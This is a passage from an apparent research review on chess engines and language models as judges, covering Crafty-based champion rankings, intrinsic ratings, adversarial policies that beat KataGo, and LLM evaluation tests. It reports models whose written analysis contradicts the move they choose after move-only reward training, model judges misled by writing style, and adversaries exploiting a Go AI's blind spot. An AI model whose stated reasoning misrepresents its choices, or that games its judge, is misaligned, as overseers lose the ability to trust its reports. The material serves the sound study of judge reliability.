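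Average loss works in a similar way. Suppose two players have true average losses of 10 and 12 centipawns a move, and the judged loss on a single move has a standard deviation of 40, partly because positions differ and partly because the judge makes random errors. The judged difference between one move by each player then has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 40 × √2, or about 57. If the errors are normally distributed, the better player comes out ahead only about 51% of the time.

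With n moves by each player, the standard error of the difference is 57/√n:

- After 500 moves each it is 2.5 centipawns, which is more than the true difference, and the ranking is right about 79% of the time.
- After 10,000 moves each it is 0.57 centipawns, and the ranking is almost certainly right.

Losses on single moves are in reality far from normally distributed, but Guid found that averages over 50 moves come close.

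Now suppose the judge also systematically marks down the better player's style by 2 centipawns a move. Both players will then average 12 centipawns, however many moves the judge evaluates. If the error is 3 centipawns, the judge will rank the worse player first about 96% of the time after 10,000 moves each.

So a judge can make up for a lack of skill by giving many verdicts, provided that its errors do not depend on whom it is judging. Guid and Bratko's model assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the players'. If the third player instead always chose the same wrong move as the judge when both went wrong, that player's share would rise from 49.9% to 58%, enough to overtake the second player.

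### Did Crafty reward players who resembled it?

In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Søren Riis (2006), a computer scientist once rated about 2300 at chess, argued that Guid and Bratko had merely found which champion played most like Crafty. He gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty misjudged at 12 plies. It rated Kasparov's crushing bishop move against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001 more than two pawns worse than its own choice and did not rank it among its twenty best moves. It counted Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen, the only clear way to win, as a loss of 41 centipawns. Riis found no move by Capablanca that Crafty completely misjudged.

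Neither example came from a title match, so neither affected the ranking. A single 200-centipawn misjudgment would hardly matter anyway, since it would add only 0.04 centipawns to an average over 5,000 moves. But one every 200 moves, or about every seven or eight games, would add a full centipawn. Lowering Alexander Alekhine's score by that much would move him from ninth to fifth. Riis's objection therefore depends on how often such misjudgments occur, and two examples are too few to show that.

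Guid and Bratko's letter with the 90%, 80% and 70% example appeared alongside Riis's article, but they had written it in response to other readers. It is a good answer to the complaint that Crafty was too weak, but it does not answer Riis's complaint about style because it assumes that errors are independent.

Riis also predicted that Crafty would tend to rank the strongest engines in reverse order, since the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty. The 2006 study had applied the method to five strong programs in their games against Kasparov, Kramnik and Michael Adams. The programs' average losses ranged from 6.2 to 9.0 centipawns, lower than any champion's. This suggests that Crafty could recognise play that was better than its own. But each program played only four to eight games, and the low losses may partly reflect habits that engines share.

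By this measure the best possible player is Crafty itself, with a loss of exactly zero. The champions were not trying to match Crafty's moves, and most had finished their careers before it existed. A player who wanted a low loss could copy Crafty's moves. This matters when a model trains on its judge's verdicts, because the training can reward the same kind of copying.

### Capablanca's simple positions

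Capablanca was known for avoiding complications, and players make fewer mistakes in simple positions. To allow for this, Guid and Bratko measured the complexity of each position. Whenever searching one ply deeper changed Crafty's best move, they added the difference in value between the best and second-best moves to the position's complexity score. Capablanca's positions had the lowest average complexity, at 27.5 centipawns. Steinitz's and those of Mikhail Tal, a famous attacking player, had the highest, at 41.0 and 40.3.

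They then calculated how much each champion would lose if all had faced the same mixture of simple and complex positions. Kramnik came first with 10.5 centipawns and Capablanca second with 11.1, still well ahead of Karpov in third with 12.9. With Tal's mixture of positions, Kasparov would have done better than Karpov.

The correction is least reliable for the deep ideas that Riis had in mind, because the measure of complexity also comes from Crafty. If Crafty misses such an idea at every depth up to 12 plies, its preferred move never changes, and the position counts as simple.

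Regan and colleagues raised a related problem. A tactician may deliberately steer the game into difficult positions, accepting some mistakes because the opponent will probably make more. Average loss penalises this strategy even when it works, because the best move for beating a particular opponent may not be the best move against perfect play. In 1927 Capablanca lost his title to Alekhine in a match of more than thirty games, although his average loss over all his title matches was lower, at 10.1 centipawns to Alekhine's 14.0.

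An average also doesn't show how a player's mistakes are distributed. Someone who loses 10 centipawns on every move has the same average as someone who plays 29 perfect moves and then gives away a knight. Jean-Marc Alliot used a strong engine to analyse 26,000 games by world champions. In CNRS News' *How should chess players be rated*, he asks whether the better player is one who usually plays better but sometimes makes serious mistakes, or one who rarely finds the very best move but avoids major errors.

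Regan and colleagues wrote in their review that Crafty's ability to rank the champions was counterintuitive and needed to be justified. Two of them were later more favourable. In *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, Haworth, Biswas and Regan report that newer data from Stockfish support Guid and Bratko's claim that Crafty's shallow analysis is enough to rank the champions accurately, even if not to rate them. The distinction between ranking and rating matters because different engines give average losses of quite different sizes, so a score of 12 centipawns means little without other players' scores from the same engine.

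### Rating players by all the moves they could have chosen

Average loss uses the values of only two moves, so it doesn't account for how hard the choice was. A player with only one legal move will always play the engine's choice, which lowers the average loss but requires no skill. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) therefore had Rybka 3 evaluate up to fifty moves in each position and estimated how likely players of different strengths were to choose each one.

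They first corrected for the size of the advantage. Players' judged losses are larger in unbalanced positions. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) found this with all four engines it tested, on 726,120 positions. People may notice differences in value less when one side is far ahead, or they may sensibly take more risks then. Either way, average loss is unfair to a player whose games are often unbalanced, and switching engines does not help. Regan and Haworth's correction gives less weight to losses far from equality. A pawn lost from a level position counts as 0.69, and a pawn lost from a two-pawn lead counts as 0.41.

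The model then describes a player by two numbers. Sensitivity, s, measures how small a difference in value the player can detect, with lower values meaning more skill. Consistency, c, measures how reliably the player avoids bad moves, with higher values meaning more skill. If move i is worse than the best move by a corrected loss of dᵢ, its probability pᵢ depends on the probability p₀ of the best move:

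yᵢ = e^(−(dᵢ/s)^c) and pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p₀. Suppose there are only two moves and the second is worse by 0.2, or about a fifth of a pawn in a level position. With the values that Regan and Haworth fitted, the model gives a player rated 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513) a 75% chance of choosing the better move and a player rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436) a 68% chance, so even a rating difference of 1,100 points is hard to see in a single decision of this kind.

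To fit the model, Regan and Haworth used games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number, with at least 5,000 moves for each level. These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009:

| Elo rating | Moves matching Rybka 3's first choice | Average corrected loss (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 5.6 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 7.1 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 8.8 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 10.2 |
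| 1900 | 45.0% | 12.5 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 13.7 |

Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3, at the search depth they used, played at a strength of 2650 to 2700. It was therefore no better than the strongest players in the table, but its evaluations still distinguished them from players rated 100 points lower, whose average corrected loss was 6.4.

The fitted model can also rate a player or a tournament from the moves played. It finds the values of s and c that best fit those moves and converts them into an Elo rating, called an intrinsic performance rating. Because the model considers the alternatives to each move, it can account for unusually difficult choices. At a tournament in Montreal in 1979, Karpov shared first place although he matched Rybka 3's first choice on only 49.9% of his moves, the lowest rate among the ten players. The average in recent world championship events was 57.5%.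 The model predicted that a player of world championship standard would match 51.1% of the time in the positions Karpov faced, so his low rate came mostly from games with few obvious moves.

Regan and colleagues later applied the method to play far above the judge's level. They used Rybka 3, at the same depth as before, to judge the finalists of three tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 for teams of people using chess engines. The finalists' combined rating was 3106, some 400 points above the judge. The margin of error was 28 points either way for all 9,474 moves together, but about 50 for a single final with some 3,000 moves. The rating is less certain than these margins suggest, because Regan and Haworth had fitted the model to players rated no higher than 2700, so 3106 is an extrapolation. Some teams had also consulted an earlier version of Rybka, and the judge would have scored any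 mistakes they copied from it as good moves wherever it made the same mistakes.

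## Positions on which engines and people disagree

The studies of grandmasters and world champions checked human play against an engine's evaluations. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, used games from Lichess to test whether two equally strong people score 50% each from positions that an engine rates as exactly equal. In many such positions, people reliably do better with one side.

### Equal evaluations, unequal results

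Park started with opening positions that occurred at least a thousand times in a large sample of games from the first half of October 2025. Stockfish 18 analysed each one to depth 28. A position counted as equal if its final evaluation was within 10 centipawns of zero and had stayed fairly stable as the search deepened. This left 1,661 positions, which players reached 16.1 million times over the whole month. Under a looser criterion, Leela also rated all but one of them equal.

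White might score well in a position just because stronger players like to play White's side of that opening. To allow for this, Park fitted a curve that predicts White's score from the players' ratings and the time control. A position's skew is White's actual average score minus the predicted one. If the predicted score is 52% and White scores 55%, the skew is +3 percentage points.

Most skews were small, with a median of about 1.8 points in either direction. To test whether they were due to chance, Park randomly split the players' accounts into two groups and measured every skew once in each group, using only games between members of the same group. Among positions from the same opening, each extra point of skew in one group went with an average of 0.69 extra points in the other. Chance alone would give 0, and random measurement error is enough to explain why the figure is below 1. When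 Park compared October with June 2026, the figure was 0.90, and it was 1.01 for June games between accounts that had not appeared in the October analysis.

In 71 positions, the skew was at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups, and in four of these it was at least 10. Some come from sharp gambits, but others are quiet positions where one side still scored 8 to 11 points more than the ratings predicted. Near equality, 100 rating points are worth about 10 points of score in these games. A skew of 5 points is therefore equivalent to a rating advantage of about 50 points, and the largest skews are equivalent to 150 rating points or more.

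The imbalance also appears in how long players took to move. In the strongly skewed positions, players on the worse-scoring side took 4.2 seconds over their next move and those on the better-scoring side took 2.5, compared with 3.2 in balanced positions from the same openings. The worse-scoring side may be harder to play. But players on the better-scoring side moved faster than players in balanced positions, which suggests that some of them had studied the line beforehand. Park's data cannot separate the two explanations, because players chose their own openings. About three quarters of the data come from blitz, so the skews might be different in slow games.

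### Best play and practical value

A position's value under best play is the win, draw or loss that perfect players would reach from it. Its practical value is the average score that players of a given strength would achieve. Stockfish's evaluation reflects winning chances between equally strong engines, so strictly speaking it is a practical value for players as strong as Stockfish.

Suppose a labeler compares two opening moves for White. The first leads to a position that the engine evaluates at +8 centipawns, where people score as their ratings predict. The second leads to a position evaluated at 0, where White scores 8 points more than predicted. A labeler that prefers the first move agrees with the engine but not with human results. The engine's 8-centipawn difference also matters very little to these players, because a difference of that size among Park's positions was associated with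 only about 0.4 points of score. The first move is the better label for a model that will play against engines, while the second is better for one that will advise club players.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposes a simple model of why one evaluation can mean different things to different players. An evaluation assumes that both sides will follow the best line, and the chance that a player finds the best move depends on how much better it is than the second-best:

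chance of finding the best move = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/d))

Here d is the difference in value that a player can barely detect, which Barthelemy sets at 10 centipawns for experts and 100 for beginners. If the gap between the two best moves is 50 centipawns at every move, two experts will follow the best line for eight plies 95% of the time, but two beginners only 2% of the time. If the gap is 300 centipawns, the beginners will succeed 68% of the time. The values of d are rough estimates, and the formula ignores all but the two best moves. It also measures only how hard a line is overall, whereas a skew like Park's would arise if one side's moves were harder to find than the other's.

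A position's value under perfect play can differ far more from its practical value when the players are unequal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results of games that Leela started without one of its rooks. Leela should lose such games easily against perfect play. In blitz, against opponents with an average rating of 2714, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. With ninety minutes per player, it scored a similar percentage only against much weaker opponents, whose ratings averaged 2166. The practical value of the extra rook therefore depends on the players' time as well as their skill.

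A judge that assesses practical value needs its own reference standard, which could be a model that predicts human games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network trained on blitz games from Lichess. It estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from a position and both players' ratings, and it predicts the next move correctly 57% of the time. One can enter different ratings for the same position to see how the position's expected value changes.

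### How far to trust the engine

Engines also disagree with one another. Guid and Bratko had ten chess programs, some of them versions of the same one, search 12 plies ahead in a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca in St Petersburg. The evaluations ranged from +0.20 to −0.35 pawns. Five favored White, four favored Black, and one was exactly 0. Versions of the same program differed nearly as much as unrelated programs did. For example, Deep Shredder 10 gave −0.35 and Deep Shredder 11 gave 0.00. Only four of the ten evaluations were within 0.10 pawns of zero, the range Park counted as equal, although Park's search went much deeper.

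A deeper search can change an evaluation drastically without changing which side is ahead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position that Stockfish evaluated as 637 centipawns in Black's favour at depth 12 and as a forced mate in eight at depth 18. A judge that had found the mate would have looked badly wrong when compared with the depth-12 evaluation.

More search helps much less with a fortress, a position in which the side with less material can hold out indefinitely because the opponent cannot break through. The extra material is still on the board at the end of almost every line the engine searches, so its evaluation stays high. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a game in which Leela reached a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its advantage at seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three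 pawns, equivalent to a winning chance of more than 99%, for over a hundred moves, but the game ended in a draw.

Monroe and Chalmers ran their own network on the same position without any search, and it gave a 76% chance of a draw. Without search, the network plays far worse than Stockfish, with a rating of about 2385 in tests against other programs. It still judged this position better than Stockfish did, having learned to recognise certain blocked structures from Leela's games against itself. Monroe and Chalmers chose the example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it does not show how often the weaker player is the better judge.

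*Diversifying AI* (2023) contains more extreme blocked positions. In one, each side has seven pawns, but Black also has five rooks and a bishop. The pawns are locked together and Black's own bishop blocks the rooks, so the game is a trivial draw. Anyone who judges the position by counting material will make the systematic error of thinking Black is winning.

### Solved games as an exact standard

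Endgame tables settle such disputes only for the positions they cover, and only about the result under best play. A table lists an ending as a draw whether it is drawn whatever the defender does or the defender must find a single saving move ten times in a row, so it gives a labeler no reason to prefer one to the other. The difference matters a great deal to people. Park reports that Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan checked human moves against endgame tables and found that mistakes depended more on the position's difficulty than on the player's skill or remaining time.

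Solved games can also show how far strong programs are from perfect play. Many of the strongest, including Leela, learn by a method that DeepMind introduced with its program AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves and predicts who will win, and a search uses both to choose a move. The program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the results of the games and to imitate the moves chosen by the search, which in effect acts as the network's judge.

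Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs in this way on two games for which they had exact solvers. One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. The program became a strong player, and 78.5% of its moves in 60 games against itself were among the best available. But every game contained at least one mistake, and the first mistake came, on average, at about the second ply. The solver's scores also reflect how quickly a player wins, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win.

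The other game was Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a square board, a player can win by leaving two arms of equal length and then copying the opponent's moves. In sample games on a 10 by 10 board, the program always made a winning move when it had one. On a 10 by 11 board, where copying no longer works, only 47% of its moves were right, and it usually went wrong on its first move. Testing it only on square boards would not have revealed these errors.

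The researchers then added the solver's best moves to the training signal and changed nothing else in the method. On the 10-by-11 board, all 60 test games were free of mistakes. In Connect Four, the share of best moves rose only to 84.9%, and every game still contained at least one mistake. The improvement suggests that the judge partly limited the original programs, since a search that relies on a faulty network passes some of its errors to the next round of training.

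### A correct move lost in the last layers

A program may choose the wrong move even though the right one ranked first at an earlier stage of its computation. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a Leela network with fifteen layers. They worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer if the later ones had added nothing. In thousands of chess puzzles, the winning move was the first choice after an earlier layer, but the network's final choice was a different move.

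The researchers examined 8,648 of these puzzles. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and disrupting that information made the winning move less likely, so its look-ahead was working. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Its last layers tended to favour safety, which is sensible in most games. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

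The network has a second output, which estimates the chances of winning from a position. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network had chosen. The network could therefore often identify the better of two moves by evaluating the resulting positions, even though it would have played the worse one. This supports the argument that judging is easier than playing, but the 97% figure is not typical of chess positions in general. The researchers selected only puzzles that had one clearly winning line and in which the network would find the rest of that line once it had the first move.

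The full engine also found the solutions with enough search. A judge that initially makes this kind of mistake can therefore correct it with more time, whereas more time did not help Stockfish in the fortress.

### What superhuman Go programs overlooked

The best-documented blind spot of a superhuman program comes from Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that uses AlphaZero's method, plays better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

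The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so as a labeler it would have given low ratings to the moves that were beating it.

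People can see the danger easily. The adversary loses to most amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

More search reduced the problem but didn't solve it. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games (72%). KataGo's developers also started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new version was almost immune to the original adversary, but the adversary, after further training, won 47% of games against it.

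Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a more thorough defence would work. A KataGo network from May 2024, which had trained longer on ring positions, lost 56% of its games to a new adversary, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of games against it when KataGo examined fewer positions per move. A Go program with a different type of neural network had the same weakness.

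These adversaries used rings of different sizes with different stones inside them. A person who understands the trick finds them all about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent who exploits what it has overlooked.

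Elo gives each player a single rating, which cannot describe these results. Based only on its games against KataGo, the adversary would be rated about 600 points above KataGo, but based on its games against people, it would be rated below most amateurs.

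## Language models that evaluate chess positions

KataGo and Leela each learned a single game by playing it. In AI feedback, the judge is usually a language model, which learned mainly from text and also receives the chess position as text. The standard notation, FEN, describes the board rank by rank, starting from Black's side, with letters for pieces and digits for empty squares. The model has to work out where every piece stands from this notation before it can evaluate the position.

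### Choosing moves and explaining them

The strongest general models now choose reasonable moves most of the time. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna from OpenAI; Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google; C1-4B, a small model that other researchers had trained to explain chess moves; and QUEEN, a new model introduced in the paper. Each played 32 games against engines of eight strengths. The models also chose a move in 1,000 ordinary positions and 1,000 tactical puzzles, and all but C1-4B predicted how play would continue. The paper used Stockfish to check the answers and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected score by at least ten percentage points.

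| Model | Rating | No mistake on first move, ordinary positions | No mistake on first move, puzzles | No mistake in whole line, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 81.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| C1-4B | lost every game | 38.8% | 43.2% | – |

The ratings are on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 and the median FIDE master, two titles lower, is rated 2470. With only 32 games, the ratings are rough, and the 130-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol could be due to chance.

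When one of the three best models avoided a mistake on its first move, the line of play it gave in support still contained a mistake in about 20% to 25% of puzzles and about 30% of ordinary positions. A judge that has to find the reply that refutes a move would rely on this kind of look-ahead.

QUEEN combines a general language model that has little knowledge of chess with a version of Leela that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. Additional layers between them give the language model access to Leela's internal activity. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these layers on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces could make a capture, in the current position or after up to eight more moves. They then had GPT-5.6-Sol write explanations for 15,000 positions, discarded those that recommended illegal moves or mistakes, and trained the model on the remaining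 8,602. At this stage, QUEEN's rating was 1782.

Seven rounds of further training raised it to 2697. In each round, QUEEN suggested three moves and analysed the positions they led to. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on that explanation if the new line was no worse than its old one. QUEEN thus learned to produce directly what it had previously found by looking ahead, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its own search.

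This does not mean a language model can supervise itself at chess. Stockfish filtered the explanations, supplied a move when all three suggestions were poor, and provided the numerical evaluations for the training data. Leela's network was also essential. When the researchers replaced it with a written list of the pieces, the model lost every game after the first stage of training.

QUEEN ends each explanation with an evaluation in pawns, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not measure how accurate these evaluations were. Their results concern choosing moves and predicting play, and a model could do both well without being able to tell how large an advantage is.

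### Rules, tactics and position judgment

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) had tested evaluation directly a year earlier in *ChessQA*. Its 3,500 questions cover the rules, patterns such as pins and forks, short tactical puzzles, position judgment, and choosing a comment that fits a move. In the position-judgment questions, the model chooses the value closest to Stockfish's evaluation from five options: −400, −200, 0, +200 and +400 centipawns from White's point of view. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers selected 100 positions for each value, all within 50 centipawns of it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

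GPT-5, the best of the 15 models, answered 79.3% of all questions correctly when it reasoned before answering. It scored 97% on the rules but only 40% on position judgment, where its wrong answers were all at least two pawns away from the right option. Its overall score implies that it solved at least 55% of the tactical puzzles, even if it made no errors on patterns and comments. The model had to name the best move itself, so guessing would almost never solve a puzzle. GPT-5 could therefore find a winning move much more reliably than it could judge how good a position was.

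Most other models were poor at tactics too. The average puzzle score over 23 runs, some with reasoning and some without, was 17.4%. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.1's total score from 39.6% to 56.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 41.7% to 51.8%. GPT-5, which scored 44.0% without reasoning, also improved with it. But GPT-5 wrote the most on position judgment, about 14,800 tokens per question compared with 11,700 per puzzle, so its low score there did not come from answering too quickly.

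The 40% score may understate GPT-5's value as a judge. A model that always chose the option next to the correct one would score zero but could still tell most winning positions from losing ones. But a side that is four pawns ahead by Stockfish's evaluation usually has extra material, so a model that only counted pieces would probably also beat 20%. Pairs of positions in which the side with more material stands worse would better test whether a model uses more than the material count.

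Some errors began when a model misread the position, before it evaluated anything. In one question, GPT-5 placed a knight on f6 that was on g6, then described a tactic that did not exist. Wen and colleagues gave two weaker models a list of the pieces along with the FEN line, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score from 24.1% to 31.0% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 14.5% to 23.5%. A small part of the gain may be artificial, because 100 of the 3,500 questions ask for exactly this list.

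### The same position in a different form

One can test a judge's consistency without knowing the right evaluation, by changing a position in a way that has a known effect on its value. *Beyond Accuracy* describes four such tests, each with 500 pairs of positions:

- Colour swap: White and Black exchange roles, so the evaluation from White's point of view should change sign.
- Mirror: the board is reversed from left to right. The evaluation should stay the same, apart from small effects of lost castling rights.
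- Rotation: a board without pawns turns by 180 degrees. The evaluation should again stay the same, because only pawns have a fixed direction of movement.
- Rewording: a description in plain English replaces the FEN line and contains the same information.

The researchers ran the tests on six models in late 2025. They called a pair consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight, after allowing for the sign change when colours are swapped. Pairs in which the model gave no evaluation or claimed a forced mate did not count as consistent. The last column gives the average difference between the model's evaluation and Stockfish's.

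| Model | Colour swap | Mirror | Rotation | Rewording | Average error (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% | 94.4% | 330 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.8% | 97.4% | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% | 88.2% | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 10.6% | 54.2% | 736 |

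All six models failed the rotation test. Gemini and Grok also failed the colour-swap test on about two thirds of the pairs, while the other models were mostly consistent when the board was mirrored or its description reworded. Kimi's scores are somewhat too low because some of its requests failed for technical reasons.

In one colour-swap pair, Stockfish gave −447 centipawns for the original and +425 for the swapped version. Claude gave −450 for both. Its first answer was within 3 centipawns of Stockfish's, but as a labeler it would have favoured the wrong side in the second position. An accuracy test that contained only the first position would not have revealed this error.

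Another test, closer to judging single moves, used pairs of positions one move apart, with nearly identical FEN lines but Stockfish evaluations that differed by at least 80 centipawns. For each pair, the researchers compared the change in the model's evaluation with the change in Stockfish's. The two changes differed by an average of 298 centipawns for GPT-5.1, the best model on this test, and 767 for Grok. A labeler with errors this large could not rank moves that differ by half a pawn.

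A model can pass all four consistency tests in the table without evaluating chess positions well, for example by rating every position as equal. DeepSeek was the most consistent model on the colour-swap and mirror tests but ranked only fourth in accuracy.

Chess engines can be inconsistent too. In 2023, Manuel Méndez and colleagues found that Stockfish sometimes evaluated equivalent positions differently, but when Axel Martin and colleagues repeated the work with deeper searches, the engine was much more consistent. It is still unclear whether extra reasoning would help language models in the same way. Gemini, the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering, did poorly, but it differs from the others in many other ways.

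### Familiar chunks or familiar text?

The failures on rotated boards resemble the difficulty chess masters have with boards that lack familiar chunks. *Beyond Accuracy* proposes a related explanation, which is that the models learned from FEN lines in their usual form, where Black's pieces mostly come near the beginning and White's near the end. Rotating the board reverses this order. After rotation, the number of positions that the models declined to evaluate rose from 355 to 1,367. In 818 of the refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour.

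The comparison with people also weakens here. A master looking at a strange position still sees which pieces are there, but has difficulty remembering or evaluating them. The models often seem to misread the board, which would spoil their evaluations even if they understood chess very well.

The rotated positions were unusual in other ways. The researchers had played random moves and then removed all the pawns, so even the original boards contained few familiar groups of pieces. The positions in the mirror test also came from random play, so the fairly good results on that test do not show that the models can do without chunks. A test closer to the experiments on people would compare positions from real games with their mirror images.

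Accuracy was much better on ordinary openings. GPT-5.1's average error on these was 112 centipawns, compared with about 340 on the random positions used for the colour-swap test. Familiarity with openings could explain the difference, but openings are also usually close to equal, so even a model that always answered zero would do better on them.

The rewording test suggests that the models do not depend entirely on FEN. GPT-5.1 gave consistent evaluations for 97.4% of the pairs, even though the text was completely different. But these positions came from normal openings, with the pieces in their usual areas of the board. Describing the rotated boards in plain English would help show whether the models have trouble with unfamiliar notation or with pieces on unfamiliar squares.

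### Analysis that does not support the move

A model's written analysis may have little influence on the move it chooses. Wen and colleagues noticed cases where GPT-5 analysed a puzzle soundly and then answered with a worse move. Kim, Wang and colleagues found in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) that training can make this mismatch common.

The researchers first trained two models of eight billion parameters each to imitate 10,000 analyses constructed from Stockfish's output. Each analysis discusses three candidate moves, gives a likely continuation and a win rate for each, and chooses the move with the highest win rate. The researchers then trained one version of each model by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding only the quality of the final move. For another version, they added a reward for the analysis. To score the analysis, a program extracted its claims about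 captures, checks, continuations and win rates and compared them with the rules and with Stockfish. The program also checked that the chosen move had the highest stated win rate.

| Model and training | Best move found | Choice agrees with own win rates | Average win-rate error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 34.6 |
| Llama, reward for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% | 73.2 |
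| Llama, reward for move and analysis | 54.5% | 98.5% | 28.6 |
| Qwen, imitation only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31.0 |
| Qwen, reward for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45.2 |
| Qwen, reward for move and analysis | 53.6% | 97.8% | 21.8 |

When the two models were rewarded only for their moves, both found the best move far more often, but their analyses got worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that the Llama model contradicted its own win rates in nearly 70% of its predictions.

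Some of these cases may be omissions rather than contradictions. The researchers report that models trained this way often gave nearly identical win rates for different moves or left them out, and the researchers counted each missing win rate as an error of 100 points. A smaller Qwen model with the same training ended with 0% agreement and an average error of 100 points, as one would expect if it had stopped stating win rates altogether. In both cases, a reader could not tell from the analysis why the model chose its move.

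To test how much the analysis influenced the choice of move, Kim and colleagues altered the win rates in the text so that the candidate moves ranked in a different order. The model rewarded for both its analysis and its move changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, while the model rewarded only for its move did so in 41.5%.

Agreement between a model's analysis and its move is weak evidence that either is right. After imitation training alone, the Llama model almost always chose the move its own analysis favoured, but this was the best move in only about a fifth of the positions. Even the models rewarded for their analysis misstated win rates by more than 20 points on average.

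### How model judges rate explanations

Kim and colleagues also asked three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate explanations from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The judges compared models rewarded for both move and analysis with models trained on the final move alone, without any sample analyses to imitate. Two versions of the Llama model each found the best move 53.9% of the time, but the explanations from the one with the additional reward averaged 3.3, while those from the other averaged 2.3.

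However, the judges were not asked to assess whether the analysis was correct. They were told to ignore the accuracy of the numbers when rating relevance and completeness. A high mark for clarity required specific moves, evaluations and win rates, but these did not have to be correct, and fluency concerned only the language. An analysis full of precise but false win rates could therefore have earned good marks. A human annotator who rated 50 of the explanations by the same criteria largely agreed with Claude, which is evidence that Claude applied the criteria sensibly, but not that the criteria measured soundness. The judges never rated the Llama model whose output had contradicted its own win rates, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed the contradiction.

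Writing style may mislead a model judge. In another run, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the analysis as part of the training reward. The resulting Qwen model often wrote as if thinking aloud, and the researchers suspect that the judge mistook this self-questioning style for careful reasoning. GPT-4o rated the Qwen model's explanations 2.2 on average, compared with 2.7 for those of a model trained on the final move alone.

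Bhaskar and colleagues separated language from chess more clearly. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol the three best lines according to Stockfish and had it rate each explanation for its moves and variations, its use of chess ideas, and its fluency:

| Model | Moves and variations | Chess ideas | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
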